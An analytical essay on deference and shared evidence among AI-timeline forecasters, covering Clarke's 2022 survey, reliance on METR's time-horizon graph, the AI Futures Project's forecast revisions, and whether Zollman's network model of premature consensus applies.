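In 2022, Clarke suspected that everything people knew about timelines might come from deferring to the same ten or so people. To defer is to move your estimate towards someone else's because of who holds it, without judging their reasons. Changing your mind because you find an argument convincing isn't deference, but it can be hard to tell which you are doing. One commenter under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* thought that people who hear a technical argument for an early date often believe they are responding to the argument when it has only given them an excuse to trust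 the speaker.

Clarke's post accepted that most people have no time to work out a timeline and must defer to somebody, but Clarke asked them to say whom. "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" is more informative than "median 2040" because it lets the listener avoid counting Ajeya Cotra's opinion twice. In another of Clarke's model answers, an imaginary person has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's forecasting framework. That person has their own view, but any errors in the framework carry over into it.

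### The 2022 survey

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey linked from a post by Clarke, who reported the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). Respondents named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most, and could name themselves. The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Respondents next most often named Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, each roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices changed the order a little but not the overall picture.

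Some of these people reason from similar assumptions, so the survey's organisers also grouped them. Cotra, her main report, Karnofsky and Christiano formed one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another, and Kokotajlo was alone in his. A respondent who deferred to Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may therefore have relied on much less than three independent opinions.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as the average of

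*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Suppose ρ is 0.5. Ten forecasters are then worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. So it may matter less whether the community relies on ten people or a hundred than how much those people's assumptions overlap.

The survey only partly supports Clarke's suspicion. A few names dominated, but many respondents said they relied on their own view, which surprised one commenter. That commenter suggested that people with their own views had more reason to respond, because having your own view is impressive. Another thought the results might show whom people *claim* to defer to. There could also be more deference than the answers show, since some of the less popular names may themselves defer to Cotra or Yudkowsky. Respondents used Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, and surveys of AI researchers less than the first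 commenter expected.

Clarke listed the survey's main weaknesses. The respondents chose to take part and probably don't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who acts on timelines. They weren't asked how much weight they gave each name, and they had to decide for themselves how much thinking makes a borrowed view independent. The answers also date from before the release of ChatGPT, and no later survey seems to have repeated the question, so they are best treated as a record of whom respondents deferred to at the time.

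### The sources forecasters share

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", estimated how much computation training a transformative AI would take by comparing it with biological quantities such as the computation done by a human brain. It then projected when somebody could afford that much. Other people could use the report's method with different inputs to get their own dates.

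One important input to Cotra's forecast was the speed at which algorithms improve. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, points out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that only one study had tried to measure this when Cotra wrote, and that its figure was far too low. Forecasters who had never heard of Cotra would have had to use the same study or guess. People can therefore share a mistake because evidence is scarce, and cutting the links between them would not fix that.

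By 2026 the most widely shared source was METR's measurement of time horizons. A model has a time horizon of five hours if it succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert five hours. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. When the graph first appeared, Todd called it perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) said that predictions about AI's economic effects and risks depend heavily on the trend. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) said the graph might be the most watched in AI. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) told LessWrong's readers that they had all seen it.

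The people behind the old source and the new one overlap. Cotra now works at METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she says she based her forecast of AI's software abilities in 2026 on METR's time horizons. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

*AI 2027* supplied a detailed scenario. Kokotajlo has said that the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR's graph came out, so the graph did not cause those views. The scenario has since become a yardstick for AI progress. In summer 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% as another way to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive.

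The same group also publishes the AI Futures Model, introduced in its current form in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). It turns assumptions about computing power, research and automation into dates for several milestones. Visitors to its website can enter their own assumptions, so, as with biological anchors, people using the same model can get different dates.

### How one forecast feeds another

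The original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered them the best single piece of evidence on that question. It also gave a little weight to the opinions of researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner than the group did.

Information also flows in the other direction. In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. Kwa describes the assumptions behind them as educated guesses, drawn from other timeline models and from "asking around". The simpler model still predicts extremely powerful AI in the 2030s, and Kwa concludes that the original's results survive simplification. This is a useful check on the original model, but not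 the independent confirmation that a model built by unconnected researchers with different data could provide.

Kwa deliberately left out time horizons. The AI Futures Model depends on an assumption about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and changing that assumption can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Two forecasters who both use the METR graph can therefore differ by two decades. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warned that there is little data to settle whether doublings get easier.

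By the summer the AI Futures Project had added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue growth. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers at those companies. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason to be more confident because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The group admits that its members may still have unconsciously chosen inputs that suited their existing views, and Eli Lifland had seen the results of a simple version of the uplift method before choosing his. The uplift method also still relies partly on METR, because Kokotajlo drew on a METR study for his estimate of current uplift, along with a survey of Anthropic's staff and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research.

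Kokotajlo's inputs also reflect deference. He assumes that programmers are currently twice as fast with AI and will be 20 times as fast when an Automated Coder arrives. The excess over normal speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Anthropic's surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo uses 5, partly because he defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think it is longer. This puts an Automated Coder about 21 months away instead of 15. His deference accounts for a good part of that difference, which readers can see only because he followed Clarke's advice and disclosed it.

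Greenblatt's forecasts also draw on METR. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged the year's progress largely by METR's time horizons. His next major update, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, cited time horizons again but added demonstrations of AI completing very large programming projects. Alexander argued from METR's graph and several related benchmarks in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

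| Forecast | Shared source | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | METR's time horizons | Whether very large training runs had produced sudden jumps |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | Structure of the AI Futures Model | Guesses from other models and from colleagues |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | METR's time horizons | Demonstrations of large programming projects |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | METR's time horizons, pace relative to *AI 2027* | Revenue, popularity of coding agents, company researchers' opinions |
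| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | METR's time horizons | Related benchmarks and experiments |
| AI Futures Project, summer 2026 | METR's time horizons, pace relative to *AI 2027* | Coding uplift, revenue |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic, pace relative to *AI 2027* | Several sources with less influence |

The table shows that METR's data can reach the same forecaster by several routes. Kokotajlo reads the data himself and also defers to Greenblatt, who has read it too. The table can't show how common it is to rely on METR, because these forecasters are unusually open about their evidence.

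### Who checks the shared source

Some of METR's readers reanalyze its time-horizon estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons and found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

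Others object to the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the tasks. METR also has doubts about how long its methods will keep up. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

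Examining its main source this closely makes the community less likely to be misled by it. But critics who reanalyse METR's data can correct its statistics more easily than its choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to better programmers and had to ask METR for the data. Assigning tasks that way might change the doubling time.

### Density and centralisation

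The complaint that everyone reads the same reports is about centralisation, the extent to which links concentrate on a few members, and not about density. A common measure of centralisation compares each member with the best-connected one:

centralisation = sum of (*d*ₘₐₓ − *d*ᵢ) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of links member *i* has, *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest number anyone has, and *n* is the size of the group. The result is 0 if everyone has the same number of links and 1 if all links lead to a single hub. The table applies the formula to a group of 91, the number of people who answered Clarke's survey.

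| Network of 91 people | Links | Density | Centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 4,095 | 100% | 0 |
| Cycle | 91 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Star with one hub | 90 | 2.2% | 1 |
| Wheel (a cycle of 90 plus a hub) | 180 | 4.4% | 0.98 |

A community where everyone reads the same reports is a star network, with the reports at the center. A star is about as sparse as a cycle, so Zollman's comparison of cycles with complete networks, which is mainly about density, is little help in understanding such a community. Bala and Goyal's royal family, a small group that everyone observes, and the hub in the averaging model are closer matches.

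Density is also a poor way to compare communities of different sizes, because people don't automatically gain contacts when their field grows. If everyone follows 20 others and they all follow back, a group of 91 has a density of 22% and a group of 10,000 has a density of 0.2%. Large research networks are nearly always sparse. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) found densities between 0.0003 and 0.001 in the collaboration networks it compared, though a few prominent universities were a short distance from the others in the network.

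The nearest thing to a map of the timeline community is a study of co-authorship among a different group, AI safety and AI ethics researchers. AI safety includes work on catastrophic risks, while AI ethics concentrates on present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

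This suggests that AI safety researchers may hear little from one group of likely critics. But people can read papers by authors they never work with, and Roytburg and Miller counted only work in conference proceedings, while forecasters mostly publish on blogs and forums. A map of the forecasters' network would have to show who reads which forecasts, how much readers change their own dates in response, and which data the forecasts share.

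### Reports of cascades and insularity

Without measurements of who defers to whom, the evidence is anecdotal. A commenter under Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter traced the claim back and found that some of those trusted people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The pattern resembles an information cascade, though Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later.

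Another commenter described "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. If a well-known sceptic such as Gary Marcus argues that current methods can't produce human-level AI, people who don't respect him might become more confident that it is near. People could ignore whole fields relevant to timelines, such as cognitive science and the history of technology, in the same way. A community that did this would be insular even if its members read its critics.

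Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found similar habits when they studied the AI safety community as outside ethnographers. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, they examined four parts of the community's culture, including AI forecasting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings: close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone will come to think alike. An ethnography can show how ideas spread through a group, but not how often people adopt them instead of judging for themselves.

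Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many AI safety researchers share funders, offices, friends and partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, one common reply was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article also says that close ties let people share information quickly and were inevitable in a small field that worked almost alone for a decade. It covers safety research in general, so it offers only indirect evidence about timelines.

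Even people who suspect social pressure disagree about its direction. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a critic of biological anchors suggested that Cotra might have adjusted other inputs to reach a respectable date, which would have made the forecast too late. The critic noted that she later shortened her timelines as opinion around her shifted, and that by her own account she did so mostly because of thinking and talking with people, not because of events. Alexander replied that looking into the report had made him doubt this explanation, since the one badly wrong input came from the only study available. He added that one can accuse anybody of this and never quite rule it out.

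Forecasters' timelines also vary a lot. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, notes that people usually frame the subject as a debate between short and long timelines. Even those who start from the same graph reach different dates. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says the recent trend suggests human-level AI in about three years, while Alexander puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 50% by 2034 and only 75% by 2045. Their definitions may explain some of that gap.

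Wiblin pays more attention to another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks. He also regards the difference between tidy and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in AI forecasting. METR's graph can't settle that question because most of its tasks are tidy, so forecasters who all trust the graph still have to decide for themselves how far it applies to messy tasks.

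## Whether the model's conditions hold for AI timelines

Nobody seems to have adapted Zollman's model to people who forecast AI, or tested it on them. Effective altruists have mentioned the Zollman effect in forum comments and short posts, and one suggested splitting the community into clusters that talk a lot among themselves and little with other clusters. Nobody has backed these suggestions with an estimate of how connected the community is or how hard its questions are.

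Other writers, including Ahmed and colleagues in their ethnography of AI safety, have raised similar worries without using the model. *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique by about ten effective altruists, uses research on collective intelligence to argue that their movement is too uniform and defers too much to its leaders.

The argument from Zollman's model therefore has to be put together from its parts. It might go like this:

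1. What forecasters believe decides what evidence anyone gathers.
2. Work on the view they favour produces no evidence about its rival.
3. The problem is hard, because few people gather evidence, they get little at a time, and the rival views predict similar results.
4. People share their data and not only their conclusions.
5. A wrong consensus would last long enough to do harm.

If all five conditions hold, a closely connected timeline community is more likely to make a lasting mistake than a loosely connected one. Two rival views are useful for testing the conditions. The fast view is that AI will soon automate AI research and progress will then speed up. The slow view is that obstacles outside the laboratory will hold progress back for many years.

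| Zollman's model | Timeline forecasting | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who runs trials | A person or organisation that produces evidence, such as METR | Most of the community only reads |
| Two treatments | The fast view and the slow view | Forecasters can spread their credence over many dates |
| A trial | A benchmark, a study of programmers or a new forecasting method | A trial may take months |
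| A link | One person sees another's results | Many people see only a graph or a date |
| Everyone uses the old treatment | Nobody builds tests that could support the unpopular view | Companies still release new AI models |

The argument also assumes that the people who produce evidence see most of one another's results. This is plausible for a few organisations that publish online, though nobody has measured it.

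### 1. Beliefs decide what evidence people gather

In Zollman's model, scientists learn about a treatment only while someone is testing it. Timeline forecasters look more like passive observers, because companies release AI models to make money, whatever forum members expect of them. METR adds results for new public models to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, although it skips some because of limited capacity. Even a forecaster who has dismissed short timelines will hear about these results.

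But measuring a new model's time horizon requires tests, and tests become less useful as models improve. With *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Yet METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were solving too many of the tasks for it to measure them well, so METR needed to design longer ones. A community that was sure AI could never complete a month-long project would see little reason to fund tests of that length.

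A few funders may also decide which tests and forecasting methods get money. According to *Doing EA Better*, effective altruists depend on a small number of closely connected funders, Open Philanthropy dominated many areas of work on existential risk, and people keep quiet about fundamental disagreements for fear of losing grants. The critique relies partly on its contributors' personal experience and was mostly written in 2022, so it is weak evidence about funding for forecasters today. Still, if a few funders do choose the tests, their credences matter more than those of thousands of readers.

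Beliefs therefore strongly influence specialised tests and forecasting methods, but have much less effect on whether any evidence arrives. This is a serious difference from Zollman's model, where a mistake becomes permanent because evidence about the better treatment stops completely. Evidence about AI timelines can become scarce or poor, but it won't stop while companies keep releasing models that people use.

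### 2. Work on one view produces no evidence about the other

In Zollman's 2007 model, a doctor who prescribes the old treatment learns nothing about the new one. To see whether forecasters can be in the same position, suppose a group believes the fast view and builds only coding benchmarks. Its critics hold a version of the slow view in which AI will excel at tidy coding tasks but still struggle with messier work.

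Suppose the fast view implies a 95% chance that some AI model will master the group's next benchmark within a year, and the slow view implies an 80% chance. If one does, the odds on the fast view rise by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If none does, they fall by a factor of four, because 0.05/0.20 is 1/4. So the group learns little from the expected result and a lot from the unexpected one, while the doctor learns nothing from either.

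The difference arises because the success rates of two treatments are separate facts, while the fast and slow views are competing predictions about the same future, so evidence against one is evidence for the other.

Coding benchmarks become as uninformative as the old treatment only if both sides expect the same scores, and their expectations are now close. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Both sides thought that AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

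They disagreed about what this would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks are poor measures of real jobs, so a perfect score on a software engineering test wouldn't show that AI could replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* side accepted that scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but by less than Narayanan and Kapoor think, and considered some suites of research and software tasks important evidence about the automation of AI research. If both sides expect AI to master every coding benchmark, our imaginary group could watch it master dozens without learning which side is right.

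The group could escape premature consensus by testing something the two sides disagree about. METR, which mostly measures AI performance on software tasks, also studies how success on benchmarks translates into real-world impact. The Asterisk contributors were working on metrics that would distinguish between the two futures they described.

The premise is therefore false in general, though it is true of people who run only tests whose results everybody expects. The argument can still hold, since Zollman's 2010 model produced the same effect with two informative treatments. But the treatments' success rates are separate facts in that model too, so a researcher can learn about one while staying wrong about the other indefinitely. It is harder to stay wrong in this way when the two views make competing claims about the same events.

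### 3. The problem is hard

Rosenstock and colleagues found that fewer links help only when the group is small, collects little data at a time, or is comparing options that are nearly equally good. Forecasters seem to face all three difficulties.

The rival views predict similar things in the short run. The Asterisk essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none, although they disagreed greatly about the long run.

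The data are also sparse. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally estimated, the uncertainty about this one model is equivalent to more than two years of progress.

A few tasks can also distort an estimate. METR put the horizon of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, which would suggest a longer horizon. The estimate was lower because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled down the whole curve METR fitted to its results.

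With so little data, very different curves can fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 15 leading models. METR had fitted an exponential curve, which rises ever faster. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid came much closer to the measured horizons, but the comparison favours it because they chose the curve to minimise exactly that error and METR had not. They argued that the data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and they did not predict a plateau. By contrast, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* used METR's revised estimates to argue that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

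However, curves that agree today may soon diverge. A sigmoid is steepest halfway to its ceiling. The best models of June 2025 had horizons of less than two hours, so Ge and colleagues' curve implied a ceiling of less than four hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at five hours. The comparison is not exact, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and somebody could fit a new sigmoid with a higher ceiling. But results from the next few models contradicted this version of the slow view. In Zollman's simulations, a treatment that works 50.1% of the time is as hard to tell from one that works 50% of the time in round 1,000 as in round one. But after 21 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months will be eight times as long as one that started at the same length and had already reached its ceiling.

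Whether the group is small depends on whom you count. In Zollman's model, only those who run trials add data. Thousands of people read about AI timelines, but few organisations measure the most advanced AI systems. *How the structure of scientific communities could impact the public uptake* (2025) extends the model by adding citizens who learn about scientists' findings. It cites experiments in which people believed a finding slightly less when they thought scientists disagreed about it. If forum readers react in the same way, agreement among a few evaluators could make thousands of people more confident without adding any evidence.

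Rosenstock and colleagues call the match between such models and real communities loose at best. Nobody knows which pair of success rates corresponds to the difference between the fast and slow views. Even so, this premise is better supported than the others, at least for the evidence that forecasters can get in any one year.

### 4. People share data as well as conclusions

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. Ge and colleagues downloaded the data to fit their curves, and Fithian compared four main ways of estimating time horizons, two of which METR had proposed. So specialists share the most influential evidence about timelines at least as fully as Zollman's scientists share theirs.

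Sharing data doesn't necessarily make forecasters agree. In Zollman's model, all scientists interpret a result the same way, so a discouraging trial pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction. METR's data led some readers to expect a possible plateau and others to see an acceleration. Rival interpretations like these can sustain both views even in a complete network. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the room for such disagreement is growing, because the results become more sensitive to choices of analysis as models saturate the task set. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on older models.

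Most people in the community never look at the data. They see a graph or hear a date, and may treat other people's accounts of it as independent evidence, as *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* warned. Sometimes outsiders cannot see the data, as with the redacted evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic. If these people converge on a mistake, the likely cause is an information cascade or double counting.

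People who run no trials can still cause a Zollman effect, because some of them give grants and others decide where to work. If a cascade among funders ends support for a kind of test, nobody will run it, even if the specialists who know the data best want to continue. A mistake could also start among a few evaluators who share everything, then spread as a cascade among people who see only their conclusions. The model's premise is true of the specialists but not of most other people, so Zollman's model can describe at most a small part of the community.

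### 5. A wrong consensus would last

Since some evidence about AI will keep arriving, a wrong consensus about timelines should eventually end. How soon depends on how strong the evidence is and whether people take it into account.

Suppose the community's credence in the true view has fallen to 0.05, which is odds of 1:19. Each quarter, evidence from outside the community favours the truth by 1.5 to 1. After *n* quarters, the odds are

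1.5^*n* / 19

After seven quarters the odds are 17.1/19, a credence of 0.47. After eight quarters, or two years, the credence is 0.57 (odds of 25.6/19), which is above one half, so the community changes its mind.

If people give the evidence half its proper weight, perhaps because it comes from critics they don't respect, they multiply the odds each quarter by the square root of 1.5 instead of by 1.5.

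| How people treat the evidence | Odds multiply each quarter by | Quarters until credence passes one half |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1.5 | 8 |
| Half weight | 1.22 | 15 |
| Quarter weight | 1.11 | 30 |
| No weight | 1 | Never |

Discounting evidence does more damage than high initial confidence. A community that started with a credence of only 0.01 in the truth, but counted the evidence in full, would recover in 12 quarters. Repetition can be as harmful as discounting. If people hear the old argument again every quarter, and each time count it as new evidence of 1.5 to 1 against the truth, their credence in the truth will stay at 0.05.

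The ratio of 1.5 is invented, and it may be too high. If the only news is that AI has mastered another benchmark, as both sides expected, the ratio might be 1.05. Recovery would then take 61 quarters, or more than 15 years. But one surprising result could have a ratio of 20 and end the consensus in a day.

A simulation by Hallgren and colleagues shows a similar delay. Sixteen researchers in a complete network saw evidence for the phlogiston theory for 80 rounds, after which the evidence began to favour oxygen. They adopted the oxygen theory only once the new observations outweighed the accumulated support for phlogiston. Before then, individual researchers went through a period of doubt about which theory to prefer.

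A permanent mistake about timelines is therefore unlikely, but it is easy to imagine one that lasts two years, which could be too long. If AI research is going to be automated in 18 months and the community thinks it will take decades, automation will happen before the community corrects its mistake. If the community instead expects automation too soon, it has more time to recover, though people may by then have given up careers or savings. Either mistake could also harm outsiders through policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that a relatively small group in AI safety has an outsized influence on policy.

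### Two treatments and many dates

All five premises treat forecasting as a choice between two views. In Zollman's model, a researcher whose credence drops from 0.51 to 0.49 stops testing the new treatment. A forecaster whose median moves from 2031 to 2029 has no reason to make such an abrupt change, because much of the probability is still on other dates. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Someone with those credences should care about evidence for both early and late dates.

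The same person also concentrated on early dates because work aimed at them has more leverage. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI research is automated within two and a half years, and a year's work is worth four times as much if it is. Preparing for the early date then has an expected value of 0.25 × 4 = 1, while preparing for later ones has an expected value of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. So it makes sense to prepare for the early date even though later ones are three times as likely. The scientists in Zollman's model never choose this way, because they always work on whatever they think is most likely to succeed.

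Leverage could protect a minority view, since people will work on a view they don't believe if their work would have more effect should it prove right. But if everybody makes the same calculation, they will all prepare for early dates, and nobody will examine the later ones they consider more likely. A community can therefore neglect a possibility without having agreed that it is false.

A two-way choice makes more sense one level up, between theories of how AI progresses. The researchers in Hallgren and colleagues' simulation have two kinds of belief. They have estimates within each theory, and they also have a degree of support for each theory as a whole. A forecaster can do the same:

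P(by 2030) = *w* × P(by 2030 if the fast view is true) + (1 − *w*) × P(by 2030 if the slow view is true)

where *w* is the forecaster's credence in the fast view. If *w* is 0.5 and the two views imply probabilities of 80% and 10%, the forecast is 45%. Now a test comes out in a way that was four times as likely on the fast view. This raises *w* to 0.8, and the forecast jumps to 66%.

Another forecaster might also say 45%, but get the number by extending a single trend. With no rival theory to turn to, this forecaster may respond to the same test by adjusting the trend slightly. Hallgren and colleagues saw something similar in simulated researchers who had only one model. Their estimates shifted when the evidence changed, but their beliefs did not reflect that a different explanation had become the better one. Comparing forecasters' published dates may therefore not reveal which of them share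 a theory. If Zollman's mechanism operates among forecasters, it is more likely to affect which theories and methods they keep testing than which year they name.

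## What timeline forecasts did from 2020 to 2026

If the timeline community had settled prematurely on a wrong date, its published forecasts should have converged while the evidence was still ambiguous and changed little in response to contrary results. They would also keep erring in the same direction, because nobody would have fixed the cause. But forecasts also converge when everyone has seen the same good evidence, so comparing the two explanations' other predictions helps tell them apart.

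| | Lock-in | Forecasters following the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of dates | Narrows without much new evidence | Narrows as evidence arrives, and widens again if results conflict |
| Contrary results | Cause small revisions or none | Cause revisions as large as equally strong supporting results do |
| Errors | Stay on one side | Fall on both sides in the long run |
| People outside the community | See the same results and don't move | Move in the same direction |

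Bayes' rule provides a further test, because it implies that forecasters should not be able to predict which way their own credences will move on average. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 in a claim, and a coming benchmark will give a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The overall chance of a favourable result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.5. That result would raise the credence to 0.64, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.16. Since the two results are equally likely, the expected credence is still 0.4. The same holds for any evidence. Forecasters whose revisions keep going the same way have therefore probably reacted too little each time, although a short run may be luck.

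### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Timelines were much longer in 2020. Ajeya Cotra's report that year put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to around 2040. The AI Futures Project has a more detailed record because it publishes regular updates with its reasons, though its milestones vary between updates.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
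| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman coder, slightly more demanding than an Automated Coder | December 2028 from the model, 2030 as Lifland's own median |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | Three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier |
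| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, according to every author |

The December 2025 revision is hard to reconcile with lock-in. The group was famous for a scenario set in 2027, and eight months after publishing it they released a model with much later dates. Two months after that, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's rapid advance from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They put the lower figure in their summary because they thought the second method was worse, although its results were more flattering. By July, new data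 had raised their estimate to about 75%.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project changed direction because AI coding had improved faster than its members expected. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo now thought that horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 for both. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability, from three years to one. This change owed more to judgement, as he made it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. If growth is simply exponential, the lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of his 18-month revision came from his impression of one model.

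Lifland's forecast moved about as far as Kokotajlo's and in the same direction, so the two forecasts remained two years apart. Both men responded to the same evidence without converging on each other's dates, as one would hope.

The August revision was small. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group felt somewhat more confident because of improved methods, but they did not rely on the model alone. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. Lifland had made a similar adjustment in 2025, when he chose 2030 over the model's December 2028 to allow for unknown problems.

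The group made one large move towards later dates and three moves towards earlier ones. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way one time in four, so the run alone is weak evidence of anything but chance.

### What METR estimated in November

The November revision was much larger, and METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took the period between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline, and judged that Anthropic's models were now getting better at well-specified tasks at around double that earlier rate. The estimate was uncertain, and the METR team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

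The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR found had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks were widens the range to 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may also make the later increase look larger than it is.

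Readers could test the public part themselves. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways for LessWrong readers. One version fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump plus a moderate acceleration. A forecaster who extends this version's line into 2027 gets a later date, because introducing a larger kind of model raises the scores only once.

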